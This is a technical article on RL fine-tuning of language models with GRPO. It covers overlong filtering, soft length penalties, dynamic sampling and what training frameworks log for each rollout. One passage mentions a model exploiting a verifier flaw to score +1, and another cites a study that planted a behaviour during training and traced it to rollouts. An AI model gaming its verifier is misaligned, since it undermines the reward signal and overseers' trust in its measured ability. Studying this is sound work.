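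It isn't obvious that training on these groups should help. If the model already solves a prompt every time, raising the probability of its responses can't improve its accuracy on that prompt, so any gain has to come from other prompts. The update may only concentrate probability on the solutions the model sampled. If every response in a group is wrong, lowering their probability makes other responses more likely, but those may be wrong too.

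Accuracy did improve in their experiments. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Dynamic sampling needed more rollouts than the other two methods to take the same number of gradient steps.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy | Rollouts | Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% | 172,032 | 49.9% | 540,672 |
| GRPO with dynamic sampling | 32.9% | 421,888 | 49.6% | 2,859,008 |
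| RL-ZVP | 33.9% | 172,032 | 55.1% | 540,672 |

With the smaller model, RL-ZVP was only one point more accurate than dynamic sampling, but it used fewer than half as many rollouts. Its advantage was much clearer with the larger model, which initially failed on nearly all its training problems and so produced an unusually large share of zero-variance groups.

In GRPO without a length penalty, a truncated response in an all-wrong group has an advantage of zero. RL-ZVP instead gives nearly all of the response's tokens a negative advantage, because the verifier counts the response as wrong. This pushes the model away from its current responses on the prompts where it most often reaches the length limit.

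The choice of metric would matter again if the soft overlong punishment were added. RL-ZVP uses its own formula only if all the rewards in a group are identical. If the trainer checked this after adding the penalty, one long response in an all-correct group of 16 would switch the whole group back to ordinary GRPO. Every token in the long response would then have an advantage of −3.87, whereas RL-ZVP's formula would have given only zero or positive advantages.

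## What training comparisons show about these changes

The calculations so far show the direction in which each operation pushes a model, but not whether the trained model ends up more accurate. Testing that requires training runs with and without the operation. Several groups have run such comparisons, and their results don't fully agree.

### DAPO's step-by-step results

In *DAPO*, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems, using 16 responses of up to 20,480 tokens per prompt. They tested each version on AIME 2024, with 32 attempts per problem.

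| Training method | AIME 2024 score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
| + higher upper clipping bound | 38 | +2 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 | +3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 |

The rows are cumulative, so the gain measured for each change depends on the changes added before it. Only overlong filtering is compared directly with plain GRPO. The soft punishment affects many of the same responses as the filter, and if their effects overlap, the one added second shows only the gain that remained after the first. The soft punishment's 3-point gain is therefore a poor guide to its effect alone. Dynamic sampling was added last, and its 8-point gain might have been larger or smaller on plain GRPO.

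The smaller gains may also be noise. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. With 32 attempts per problem, the standard error from sampling the answers is at most 1.6 points, but this excludes variation between training runs, and the paper reports a single score for each method. Yu and colleagues value the token-level loss for making training more stable and the growth in response length healthier, rather than for its 1-point gain.

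In a separate test on a baseline setting, training with dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy in fewer steps and less time, although each step needed more rollouts.

### Whether the best run used overlong filtering

According to the notes in nano-verl's recipe, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering because it overlaps with the soft punishment. This conflicts with the table, which implies, if read as a running total, that the 50-point run used both. The recipe credits Yuxuan Tong and Guangming Sheng with the implementation and the experiments, and both are on DAPO's list of contributors, so the notes are close to a first-hand account.

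The notes don't show which rows used the filter. The researchers may have dropped it when they introduced the punishment, in which case the rise from 38 to 41 reflects replacing the filter with the punishment rather than using both.

The recipe also lists three reproduction runs, which can be set beside the paper's scores:

| Setup | Paper | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Full DAPO | 50 | 52 |
| Without dynamic sampling | 42 | 50 |
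| Without dynamic sampling or token-level loss | 41 | 44 |

Together, the two techniques add 9 points in the paper and 8 in the reproduction. Dynamic sampling accounts for 8 of the 9 points in the paper but only 2 of the 8 in the reproduction, where the other technique accounts for the remaining 6.

The reproduction's 6-point difference for the token-level loss is hard to interpret because the run that scored 44 points used different GPUs and an older version of vLLM. The other two runs used the same hardware and software, so the 2-point gap between them is a cleaner comparison, though each configuration was run only once.

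The recipe doesn't implement overlong filtering, so the 52-point run must have trained without it. This means the filter isn't necessary to reach DAPO's headline result of 50 points. It is less certain what the model in the original 50-point run learned from its truncated responses.

The filter could make a large difference. In a group of 16 responses with eight correct answers, four finished wrong answers and four truncated responses, the soft punishment gives advantages of +0.96, −0.58 and −1.35 respectively. If the finished responses have 5,000 tokens each, the truncated ones contain 58 percent of the group's tokens and supply about 69 percent of the training signal, measured by absolute size. With the filter on, they would supply none. Someone who knows only the scores can't tell whether training worked mainly to suppress unfinished responses or ignored them.

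### A short task where neither operation helped

He, Luo and colleagues (2025; not the He and colleagues at Skywork AI) compared overlong filtering with the soft punishment in *VL Norm*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for 1,000 steps on CountDown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The standard limit was 3,072 tokens, with ten responses per prompt. They tested three versions of DAPO, all with dynamic sampling, a higher clipping bound and the token-level loss. One added overlong filtering, one added the soft punishment, and one had neither.

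Neither the filter nor the punishment was effective. Training with the filter produced the longest responses, probably because truncated ones were no longer penalized. The punishment produced the shortest, and the researchers think this limited both exploration and accuracy.

The punishment in this test was much harsher than DAPO's. Its buffer was 2,048 tokens. If the buffer ended at the length limit, as in DAPO's formula, it began at 1,024 tokens and covered two thirds of the permitted length, compared with one fifth in DAPO. The verifier also scored answers 1 or 0 instead of +1 or −1, so a correct response that used the whole limit would score no higher than a short wrong one. The result is good evidence against this version of the punishment but weaker evidence against DAPO's.

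The researchers' own method changes the loss weights but not the rewards. In its standard form on CountDown, each token's weight is inversely proportional to the length of its response, so a 3,000-token response has the same total weight as a 1,000-token one. DAPO's token-level loss would give the longer response three times as much. GRPO's original averaging also weights the two responses equally, but each token counts for less as responses get longer, and the researchers argue that this makes the updates shrink during training. Their method rescales the weights so that the weight per token, averaged over the group's responses, does not depend on response length.

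A run combining this weighting with dynamic sampling and the higher clipping bound scored 91.3 percent on 1,000 held-out puzzles, while an otherwise identical run without dynamic sampling scored 84.7 percent. He, Luo and colleagues attribute the 6.6-point gain to dynamic sampling. But both runs had the same number of steps, and dynamic sampling generates more responses per step, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

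### The same filter at different limits

In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, which has no instruction training, and the instruction-trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with length limits of about 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. Their standard setup used eight responses per prompt, and the published configuration lists one random seed.

Overlong filtering clearly helped when the response limit was 8,000 tokens, but helped very little at 20,000. Responses were shorter with the filter than without it at the 8,000-token limit, and longer at the 20,000-token limit.

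Liu and colleagues searched backwards from the cutoff for repeated text to find out what the filter was removing. With a 20,000-token limit, many truncated responses were repetitive and would probably never have ended. With an 8,000-token limit, more of them were cut off while the model was still reasoning. They conclude that the filter suits tasks that need short or medium-length reasoning, because there it gives the model an incentive to be concise.

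That explanation isn't quite right, because a masked response gives the model no incentive either to finish or to keep writing. In the earlier calculation, masking could only weaken the pressure to finish, but that calculation assumed that every truncated response counts as a failure. The researchers found that some did not, because weaker models sometimes gave the right answer and then kept writing until they hit the limit. The verifier found the answer and scored these responses 1.

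Suppose two of eight responses score 1, and one of those two gives its answer after 2,000 tokens and then repeats itself for another 6,000. Without the filter, each of those 6,000 tokens has an advantage of +1.73, so training reinforces the repetition. Masking the response removes that reinforcement, which could well make later responses shorter.

One more of their findings fits this account. During training of the instruction-tuned model without the filter, repetitive responses made up a growing share of the truncated ones. With the filter, the share fell and stayed low. (A share can also fall because the other truncated responses become more numerous. Ten repetitive responses are half of 20 truncated ones but only a quarter of 40.)

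The paper also proposes a simpler recipe, Lite PPO, which beat DAPO on the base models without any special treatment of overlong responses. Lite PPO also drops several of DAPO's other techniques, so the comparison can't show which omission helped.

### Gains that disappear with more room

At Skywork AI, He and colleagues compared the two masks described earlier with no mask. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already wrote long chains of reasoning, on 16 responses per prompt with an 8K-token limit.

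Masking before the group comparison raised the accuracy of finished responses, as intended, but overall training accuracy declined alongside the rise in truncation described earlier. Without a mask, overall accuracy rose, while the accuracy of finished responses fell sharply in the early steps.

This fall doesn't have to mean that the model got worse at reasoning. Suppose half the problems are easy, and the model always finishes its responses to them and gets 90 percent right. On the other half, it finishes only 20 percent of its responses and gets 40 percent of those right. About 82 percent of finished responses are then correct. If the model learns to finish every response to the hard problems, with the same 40 percent accuracy, that figure drops to 65 percent, even though the model is no worse at either kind of problem. Overall accuracy rises from 49 to 65 percent.

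After training, the researchers ran a more informative test on AIME 2024, with a 32K-token limit that let nearly every response finish. All three treatments had the same accuracy, but the model trained without a mask used fewer tokens, so the researchers left the mask out of their final recipe.

A related experiment suggests that early truncation did no lasting harm. One run used a 16K limit throughout, and another used 8K for the first 540 steps and 16K after that. Both reached about 60 percent on AIME 2024, and the second took roughly 100 fewer hours to train over 1,000 steps. In the second run, response length and accuracy began to rise as soon as the limit increased. The result may not hold for a permanently short limit. In the 4K study by Wang and colleagues, where the limit never increased, accuracy gradually declined late in training.

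### Larger runs with forced answers

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) interrupted responses that used up their allowance for thinking. The software inserted a notice that time was up and let the model write a final answer. The verifier could then score that answer instead of treating the response as a failure by default.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model, mathematics problems and 16 responses per prompt. The model had 12,288 tokens for thinking and 2,048 for its solution. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems and fitted an S-shaped curve to it to estimate the accuracy each method would approach with unlimited training.

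Replacing the forced answers with a length penalty did not improve results. More generally, the researchers found that length penalties mainly affect how quickly a model approaches its performance ceiling and have little effect on the ceiling. Increasing the generation limit from 14K to 32K tokens raised the ceiling but slowed learning at first.

They also tested a filter that, unlike dynamic sampling, drops zero-variance groups without replacing them. In a first round of experiments, with up to 4,000 GPU-hours per run, the filter raised the estimated ceiling. The researchers then removed one component at a time from their finished recipe and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in efficiency. This weakens the case for a large effect on final accuracy, which the earlier calculation had given little reason to expect.

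Khatri and colleagues skipped the refilling step because they expected it to act like a larger batch. Larger batches raised the performance ceiling in their experiments, which indirectly supports dynamic sampling. Permanently removing any problem that the model had solved at least 90 percent of the time also raised the ceiling.

This study also helps in judging the others, because the researchers trained with their finished recipe three times. The estimated ceilings varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, and the researchers adopted a margin of error of 0.02, or 2 percentage points, measured on 1,000 problems. Two of the five steps in DAPO's table are no bigger than 2 points, and they were measured on a test with 30 problems.

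Software details can affect results more than any rule about length. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A change in vLLM version, as in the 44-point reproduction of DAPO, is therefore not negligible.

### Filtering when the loss has other terms

Dropping zero-variance groups should matter more when the loss includes a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) tests this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a limit of 8,192 tokens, and batches of 256 prompts with 16 responses per prompt.

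On hard problems, training was unstable and entropy rose sharply when the model found one of its rare correct answers. Applying the filter to the KL and entropy terms as well reduced the instability but didn't remove it. Training was most stable with neither term in the loss, and the final recipe keeps them only for easy problems. The filter can't stop these terms from acting on the groups that remain, which on very hard problems consist mostly of wrong answers.

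*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid zero-variance groups, rather than discard them, when training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Widening the model's exploration cut the overall rate of these groups by 17 percent, and after further changes about 5 percent of groups still had identical rewards. These figures don't measure how much accuracy the model gained from having more groups with a training signal.

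### Where the results agree and why they differ

The evidence on overlong filtering is the most mixed:

| Study | Starting model | Limit in tokens | Length or truncation with the filter | Accuracy with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | 20,480 | No figures | 30 to 36 on AIME 2024 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and its base model | 20,000 | Longer | Little change |
| Liu and colleagues | The same | 8,000 | Shorter | Clear gain |
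| He and colleagues (Skywork) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8,000 | Less shortening, or more truncation | Same when tested at 32K |
| He, Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 3,072 | Longest | No gain |

In most of these settings, the filter leads to longer responses or more truncation, as expected when unfinished responses are not penalized. The exception is the 8,000-token run in which some truncated responses had scored as correct. There is also fairly good agreement that a model can reach high accuracy without the filter, since the 52-point reproduction of DAPO and Skywork's final recipe both did.

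Dynamic sampling has a better record, though its effect varies widely. It added 8 points in DAPO's table, 2 in the reproduction and 6.6 on CountDown. In Le and colleagues' experiments, it added 1.8 points with a small model and lowered the score by 0.3 with a larger one. These figures compare runs by training step or by final score, which favours dynamic sampling because it uses more rollouts per step.

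Some of the disagreement about filtering probably comes from how the token limit compares with the model's usual response length. Skywork's starting model averaged about 12,500 tokens on AIME 2024 under a longer limit, so an 8K limit cut off a lot of sound reasoning. When a model rarely needs 8K tokens, the responses that reach the limit are more likely to be repetitive.

The best weighting also depends on the task. He, Luo and colleagues got their best results on CountDown with the weighting that most reduced the influence of long responses. On mathematics, a milder weighting did better, though only slightly with the larger model, perhaps because long responses there contain more worth learning.

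Neither explanation accounts for the difference between the first two rows of the table. Both studies trained models on mathematics with limits of about 20,000 tokens, yet one found a gain of 6 points and the other almost none. The models differ in size, and each result may rest on a single run, so the difference could be due to the model or to chance.

The order of operations is another possible cause. Of these studies, only Skywork's specifies whether truncated responses still count towards the group's mean, so the other rows may not all describe the same operation. With the same model, data and limit, that choice alone determined whether training accuracy rose or fell.

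## What training frameworks log and what they leave out

A reader would need the runs' own records to find out how most of these studies treated truncated responses in the group's mean, and what those records contain depends on the training software. Open-source frameworks log averages at regular steps, and several can also save a table of individual rollouts. Developers use these records mainly to check that a run is going well, and the records rarely contain everything needed to work out how a rollout affected the model.

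### The saved table in TRL

TRL is the Hugging Face library that contains the trainer discussed in earlier sections. When `log_completions` is on, TRL's April 2026 code saves a file with one row per rollout. Each row contains the step, prompt, response, value from each reward function, advantage, and any columns the developer has added.

Rows with the same prompt form a group, so a reader can recompute the group's mean reward. If the developer wrote separate reward functions for correctness and length, each has its own column, so the verifier score is recorded separately from the length penalty. These columns show the values before weighting, so computing the total also requires the weights from the configuration. The reader can also tell from the advantages whether the trainer divided by the standard deviation. With rewards of ±1, a group of two correct and two incorrect answers has advantages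 of ±0.87 with the division and ±1 without it.

However, the table omits the truncation mask, the off-policy mask and the vLLM mask. For the earlier group of three correct answers and one truncated response, it lists advantages of +0.5 for each correct answer and −1.5 for the truncated one, whether or not the trainer masks truncated responses. With the mask on, the truncated response contributed nothing, but a reader would conclude that training strongly discouraged it. If a truncated response had already given the right answer, its advantage would be positive, and a reader could wrongly conclude that training encouraged it.

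The text doesn't reliably show which responses were truncated, because the trainer removes special tokens, including the end marker, before saving it. A response that ends mid-word was probably truncated, but one cut off at the end of a sentence looks finished. If the model used tools, the response column also contains the tools' output, without the special tokens that separated it from the model's own text.

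A developer can add a truncation column with a few lines of code. The trainer passes each reward function the response's token numbers, which still include the end marker, and a function called `log_extra` that adds a column to the table:

```python
def record_truncation(completions, completion_ids, log_extra, **kwargs):
    log_extra("truncated", [ids[-1] not in end_ids for ids in completion_ids])
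    return [0.0] * len(completions)
```

Here `end_ids` holds the end marker and the padding token, as in the trainer's test, so the column has the same weaknesses as that test. The function returns zero for every response, which leaves the total reward unchanged. This method doesn't work for the other masks, because reward functions don't receive the vLLM ratio and the trainer applies the off-policy test at each gradient step, after the rewards are computed.

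The trainer keeps only the latest batch of rollouts in memory and saves it to a file when it logs. If it generates a batch at every step but logs every ten steps, nine out of ten batches are never saved. If it instead spreads one batch over several steps and logs at each one, the same rollouts appear in several files under different step numbers. The trainer shuffles the batch before dividing it among those steps, so the files don't show which step used which rollout.

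The trainer also stores evaluation rollouts in the same place as training rollouts and names each file by step alone, so an evaluation can overwrite the training rollouts from that step. No column shows whether a rollout came from training or evaluation.

With `log_unique_prompts` on, the trainer sends only one rollout per prompt to the table in the online dashboard, so developers can't recompute the group's mean there. The saved file still has all the rollouts.

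### Why averages can't be assigned to rollouts

Without the table, a reader has only averages. Hugging Face's documentation from June 2026 defines `completions/clipped_ratio` as the share of responses that were truncated, and `frac_reward_zero_std` as the share of samples whose group had no variation in reward. (The similarly named `clip_ratio` concerns the clipping of probability ratios and has nothing to do with length.)

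Very different batches can have the same averages. Suppose two batches each contain four prompts with four responses per prompt, and the verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else:

| Prompt | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 truncated | 4 finished but wrong |
| Second | 4 correct | 4 correct |
| Third | 2 correct, 2 finished but wrong | 2 correct, 2 truncated |
| Fourth | 2 correct, 2 finished but wrong | 2 correct, 2 truncated |

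Both batches have an average reward of 0.5, a `clipped_ratio` of 0.25 and a `frac_reward_zero_std` of 0.5. In batch A, the truncated responses are all in a zero-variance group, so they have no effect. Training discourages only finished wrong answers in that batch, whereas in batch B it discourages only truncated responses. Masking truncated responses would remove all the negative advantages from batch B and none from batch A.

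Logging more averages wouldn't necessarily help. Even Trinity's separate statistics for scores, rewards and advantages would have the same averages in both batches.

`frac_reward_zero_std` can also be misleading. In the April code, it uses whichever standard deviation the trainer divides by. If the developer chooses the standard deviation of the whole batch, the option based on Liu and colleagues' work, the metric no longer counts groups. It would be 0 for both batches above, even though half of their groups have no variation. It also uses the total reward, so a group of correct answers counts as varied if one of them has a length penalty.

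With truncation masking on, the average entropy excludes masked responses, while the average reward and response length still include them. If every response on one device is masked, that device reports an entropy of zero, and the trainer includes the zero when it averages across devices. Three devices at 2.0 and one at zero would average 1.5. This drop would only mean that more responses hit the length limit, though developers watch for falling entropy as a sign that the model's choices are becoming less varied.

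### A run in which every reward was zero

An average can reveal individual values when it is at an extreme. For example, a public log from a 75-step run with Hugging Face's trainer shows that 84 percent of responses were truncated at the first step and every group had zero variance. The average reward, its standard deviation, the loss and the size of the gradient were all zero at that step.

The log's length and token counts imply a batch of 32 responses. Of these, 27 stopped at the default limit of 256 tokens, and five finished after an average of 94 tokens. Every response must have scored 0, because the average reward and its standard deviation were zero.

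The log doesn't show why the 27 truncated responses scored zero. Some may have been close to a correct answer, or they may have been repeating the same text. A faulty reward function that always returned zero would also produce these figures.

Truncation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. All 864 responses in the first 27 steps scored 0, including the 218 that finished, so raising the length limit might not have helped. Reading a few of the finished responses would probably show why they scored 0, but the log contains no text.

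Even with the length of each response, a reader couldn't be certain which ones were truncated. At step 21, the longest finished response had 256 tokens, the same as a truncated one.

In this run, the zero gradient is much better evidence than the zero loss that the rollouts had no effect. Swift's *GRPO*, a documentation page for ms-swift, describes a loss at or near zero as normal. If the trainer uses each batch for a single gradient step, with the `grpo` loss and no KL penalty or vLLM correction, the logged loss is zero however much the model changes, because the advantages in every group add up to zero.

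Under the same conditions, masking the truncated response in the group with three correct answers lowers the logged loss from 0 to −0.375, because it removes an advantage of −1.5 and leaves three of +0.5. A loss that stays clearly below zero in such a run therefore suggests that a mask is removing failures, although it doesn't show which ones.

With dynamic sampling enabled, verl's trainer would eventually have stopped a run like this with an error. Hugging Face's trainer keeps zero-variance groups in the batch, so the run continued.

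### ms-swift

The ms-swift 4.4 documentation describes a similar table with fewer columns: the step, the prompt, the response, the value from each reward function and, optionally, the response's average entropy. It does not list the advantage or the mask.

The file leaves out the advantage, but if it contains the whole group, a reader who knows the reward weights and the normalisation setting can calculate it. Masking is a bigger problem, because the rewards don't show whether a mask later removed the response. To add other columns, the developer has to change the trainer's own code, whereas in TRL a reward function can add them.

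Many of ms-swift's averages have the same names as TRL's but don't always mean the same thing. TRL calculates `reward_std` over the whole batch, while ms-swift calculates it within each group and averages the results. Suppose the model always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half, with scores of 1 and 0. `reward_std` would be about 0.5 in TRL and 0 in ms-swift. Only the ms-swift value shows that the batch contains no training signal.

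When the overlong filter is on, ms-swift leaves truncated responses out of its KL and `clip_ratio` averages. If every response on one GPU is truncated, the KL average becomes "not a number", which a developer is more likely to notice than the zero that TRL would add to its entropy average in the same case.

### verl

In an October 2025 copy of verl's DAPO trainer code, the trainer resets its metrics at the start of each generation round. If a round doesn't fill the batch, the trainer discards that round's metrics and runs another round, which a comment in the code acknowledges.

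The only metrics this version could lose are those for a KL penalty in the reward, which DAPO doesn't use. A larger gap is that it logs average reward and length only for the filtered batch, not for everything the model generated. Computing the same statistics before filtering as well would close this gap.

The log does include the number of rounds, which gives a rough idea of how many groups passed the filter. With nano-verl's sample settings of 1,536 prompts per round and 512 per update, a single round means anywhere from a third to all of the groups passed. After a round that falls short, the trainer also prints the number of groups collected so far, but it doesn't print the final number.

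Developers can save individual rollouts by setting `rollout_data_dir`. The trainer saves them after the update, from the batch it just trained on, so the file omits zero-variance groups and surplus groups. If the model exploited a flaw in the verifier on every attempt at some problem and scored +1 each time, the filter would drop the group and none of those attempts would be saved. They would have had no effect on that update, but someone reading the file would badly underestimate how often the model behaved this way.

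The additional reward fields, such as whether the answer was correct, come from a different set of rollouts than the saved batch. The trainer passes the saving function the fields for the whole last round, in their original order. With the sample settings, that is 24,576 values per field, alongside a batch of 8,192 rollouts. The batch may also include rollouts from earlier rounds, which the fields don't cover.

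With the filter off, the batch and the separate list of fields have the same number of entries, but the entries may be in a different order. The trainer can reorder the batch before the update to spread the work evenly across GPUs, while the list keeps the old order. Pairing them by position could then attach one response's accuracy to another. The trainer also stores the fields inside the batch, where they stay with the right rollouts, so saving that copy would avoid the problem.

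Two of the optional fields concern length, and the trainer records them only if the developer turns on logging for the overlong buffer. `overlong_reward` is the penalty, and `overlong` is true whenever there is a penalty. With DAPO's settings, a response that finishes normally after 17,000 tokens is marked as overlong, so developers can't use `overlong` to count truncated responses. `overlong_reward` is more useful for this because, at the standard penalty factor, a value of −1 means that the response filled all 20,480 tokens, and nearly all such responses will have been truncated.

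### NeMo RL

NVIDIA's guide for NeMo RL 0.5.0 describes two counters for dynamic sampling. `dynamic_sampling_num_gen_batches` is the number of rounds needed to fill the batch, and `dynamic_sampling_num_discarded_valid_samples` is the number of rollouts that passed the filter but didn't fit. The guide for version 0.6.0 describes the same sampling procedure.

Together, the counters give the number of rollouts that passed the filter. In the earlier example, 30 percent of groups passed, and the trainer needed two rounds of 24,576 responses. NeMo RL would train on 8,192 of the responses that passed and report the other 6,560 as discarded. The total is 14,752 out of 49,152, or 30 percent. With just verl's number of rounds, one could only narrow the pass rate to between about 17 and 33 percent, even assuming that it was the same in both rounds.

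NVIDIA intends the counters to help users tune the number of prompts per round. The guide suggests raising that number if the trainer regularly needs many rounds, and lowering it if one round is always enough and the trainer often discards more than half a batch of useful rollouts.

The counters don't show why groups failed the filter. Suppose 30 percent of groups pass and their average score, which NeMo RL logs as `filtered_reward`, is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every response in the dropped groups was correct, the model's overall average was 0.85, and it may need harder problems. If every one was wrong, the average was 0.15, and the model may need easier problems or a longer length limit.

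Later versions of NeMo RL may save more data. NVIDIA's index of the development code from August 2026 lists a module called `train_data_dump`. The name suggests that it saves training data to a file, which could let users examine individual rollouts as well as totals.

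## The per-rollout records needed to reconstruct the signal

Suppose a model writes four responses to one problem under the length settings of *DAPO*, where the soft penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and generation stops at 20,480. Responses A and B are correct, with 9,000 and 18,432 tokens respectively. C gives a wrong answer after 6,000 tokens, and D hits the limit without an answer. Their verifier scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

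These scores fit several different updates. The table gives the advantages under four treatments of length, using the standard deviation that divides by the number of rollouts:

| Treatment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Soft penalty | +1.15 | +0.73 | −0.52 | −1.36 |
| D masked after the comparison | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | None |
| D masked before the comparison | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 | None |

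C's score is −1 in every row, but its advantage ranges from −0.52 to −1.41. With the soft penalty, D's reward of −2 lowers the group's mean, so C is closer to it. When the trainer masks D before the comparison, C is the only failure left in the group.

The loss divisor widens the range further. The group has 53,912 tokens, or 33,432 without D. With the soft penalty and no mask, C's 6,000 tokens have a total training signal of −0.058. If the trainer masks D before the comparison and divides the loss by the remaining tokens, C's signal is −0.254, more than four times as large.

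### The fields of the record

To recover C's signal, a reader needs to know every choice that could have changed it. This leads to the following record for each rollout:

| Field | Question answered | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, group and policy version | Which rollouts did the trainer compare, and which version of the model wrote them? | The reader can't put the groups back together |
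| Length, limit in force and stop reason | Did the model end the response itself? | D looks like an ordinary wrong answer |
| Verifier score and version | What did the verifier return, and under which rule? | A new scoring rule looks like a change in the model |
| Every reward term | How much of the reward came from correctness? | B's penalty disappears into a total |
| Group members, mean and deviation used | Which rewards formed the baseline? | Masking before and after the comparison look the same |
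| Advantage | What did the trainer calculate? | The reader has nothing to check a recalculation against |
| Mask and every reason for it | Which tokens entered the loss? | A rollout without effect looks like a punished one |
| Loss divisor | How much did each token count? | The reader knows the direction of the signal but not its size |
| Importance weight | How far had the model moved since sampling? | The reader can't tell whether clipping or a correction changed the signal |
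| Kept, dropped or surplus, and why | Did the rollout reach the update? | Averages describe only part of what the model wrote |
| Code and settings version | Which formula applies? | The reader has to guess how the other fields fit together |

Some software already keeps the less common of these fields. RLinf's *Replay Buffer Tutorial* describes trajectory file names that include an identifier for the model's weights and the number of updates so far. Dressage, an agent-training system listed among the projects built on the slime training framework, records the probability of each token, the loss masks and the weight version. It also records expert routing, which matters for models that send each token through only some of their sub-networks.

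The verifier's version belongs in the record because scoring rules change. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) used generated counting problems with whole-number answers. The first scoring rule required an exact answer line and rejected common variants, such as an answer in bold type. It marked 3,326 correct answers wrong across 49,600 base-model responses. Chaudhry replaced the rule before training began. If a developer made the same change halfway through a run, the average score would jump without any improvement in the model.

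The reward terms have to stay separate because their sum isn't always enough to recalculate the advantage. Hugging Face's trainer has an option that normalises each reward function within the group, adds the results and then normalises the totals across the batch. If correctness and length are separate functions with equal weights, even a tiny length penalty can then count as much as correctness. With the four responses above as the whole batch, C would have an advantage of only −0.05, because its short length almost makes up for its wrong answer.

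A reward function in this trainer can also return no value for a response. By default, the trainer skips missing values when it adds up the terms, so a response without any values gets a total of 0, halfway between right and wrong on the ±1 scale. In a group with one correct answer, two wrong ones and one unscored response, the unscored response has an advantage of +0.26. If missing values and genuine zeros are both recorded as 0, a reader can't tell whether the response was scored.

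A single mask value per rollout can miss changes to individual tokens. Chaudhry's first recipe for rejection-sampling fine-tuning didn't train the token that ends a response, and truncation on the validation problems rose to 36 percent. A field that only recorded whether each response was in the loss would have marked them all as included. Comparing the number of tokens in the loss with the length of the response would have revealed the missing token.

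The record needs to include the gradient step along with the importance weight, because the same advantage can have a different effect at the first of DAPO's 16 gradient steps than at the last. For most purposes, the average probability ratio and the share of clipped tokens are probably enough. An exact calculation requires the ratio for every token.

The record should identify the whole software environment as well as the training code, because runs with the same code version can use different software. The three runs in nano-verl's list of reproduction runs all use code commit 4f80e4 but have different versions of vLLM. According to the same page, turning on CUDA graphs, which can speed up GPU work, might reduce a model's performance for reasons still under investigation.

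### Rows for rollouts the trainer discards

The record also has to cover rollouts that never reached an update. In the earlier example of dynamic sampling, the trainer generated 49,152 responses in two rounds, and 30 percent of the groups passed the filter:

| Status | Rollouts |
|---|---|
| Kept for the update | 8,192 |
| Passed the filter but surplus | 6,560 |
| Dropped because the whole group scored the same | 34,400 |

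A file with only the first row would leave out five sixths of what the model wrote. With all three rows, a reader can calculate the model's true average score and truncation rate, and see whether the dropped groups were too easy or too hard.

The record of why a group was dropped should include the metric and its values, because a filter on accuracy and a filter on the shaped reward can disagree about whether to keep the same group.

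Surplus groups need their own label, because combining them with the zero-variance groups would make the training problems look less suitable than they were.

### What the record costs

nano-verl's sample settings produce 1,536 × 16 = 24,576 rollouts per round. A row of 200 bytes has room for 25 numbers of 8 bytes each, which covers the fields in the table if short codes stand for the reasons and the settings are in a separate file. The rows for one round then take up about 5 MB.

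The text takes much more space. If every response ran to 20,480 tokens, a round would have about 503 million tokens, or 2 GB at 4 bytes per token. Also storing the probability each token had when it was sampled would double that. Over 1,000 rounds, the rows take about 5 GB and the tokens up to 2 TB.

A developer with limited storage could keep every row and save the tokens for a random 5 percent of groups, which would take up to 100 MB per round. Saving whole groups is better than saving single responses, because a response's advantage depends on the others in its group. Choosing the groups before the verifier scores them keeps the sample from favouring successes or failures.

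Chaudhry's evaluations suggest that saving the model's checkpoints and regenerating the text later, instead of storing it, is unreliable. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, without random sampling. All 1,396 responses repeated on the same machine were identical, but on a different machine 6 to 10 percent of problems changed between right and wrong. Training samples tokens at random, so regenerated rollouts would differ even more unless the developer also reproduced the random numbers exactly.

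In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a small model during GRPO training and tested whether existing methods could trace it to the responsible rollouts. The training logs contained hashes instead of text. A hash is a short code that can confirm whether a given text matches the original but can't restore it, so Nautiyal had to analyse new responses from a saved checkpoint. For one checkpoint, two fresh sets of responses led to opposite conclusions about whether a tracing method did better than chance.

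### Replaying the calculation

With a complete record, a reader can repeat the trainer's arithmetic without running the model:

1. Count the rows. The total should equal the number of rounds times the prompts per round times the responses per prompt, and the kept, dropped and surplus rollouts should add up to it.
2. Multiply each reward term by its weight and add up the results. The sum should match the recorded reward.
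3. Recalculate the filter metric for each group and check that the trainer kept or dropped the group accordingly.
4. Recalculate the mean, the standard deviation and the advantages from the listed group members, and compare them with the recorded values.
5. Apply the mask and check the divisor against the token counts.
6. Multiply each advantage by the rollout's loss weight to get its training signal.
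7. Apply clipping and any importance weights, if the record includes them.

Step 4 has to use the same standard deviation as the trainer. Hugging Face's April 2026 code computes it by dividing by G − 1, then adds 0.0001 to the result. With the soft penalty, this gives A, B, C and D advantages of +1.00, +0.64, −0.45 and −1.18. These are closer to zero than the values in the opening table only because the standard deviation is different.

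For a loss that averages over tokens, step 6 is

$$S_i=\frac{m_i\,n_i\,\hat{A}_i}{N}$$

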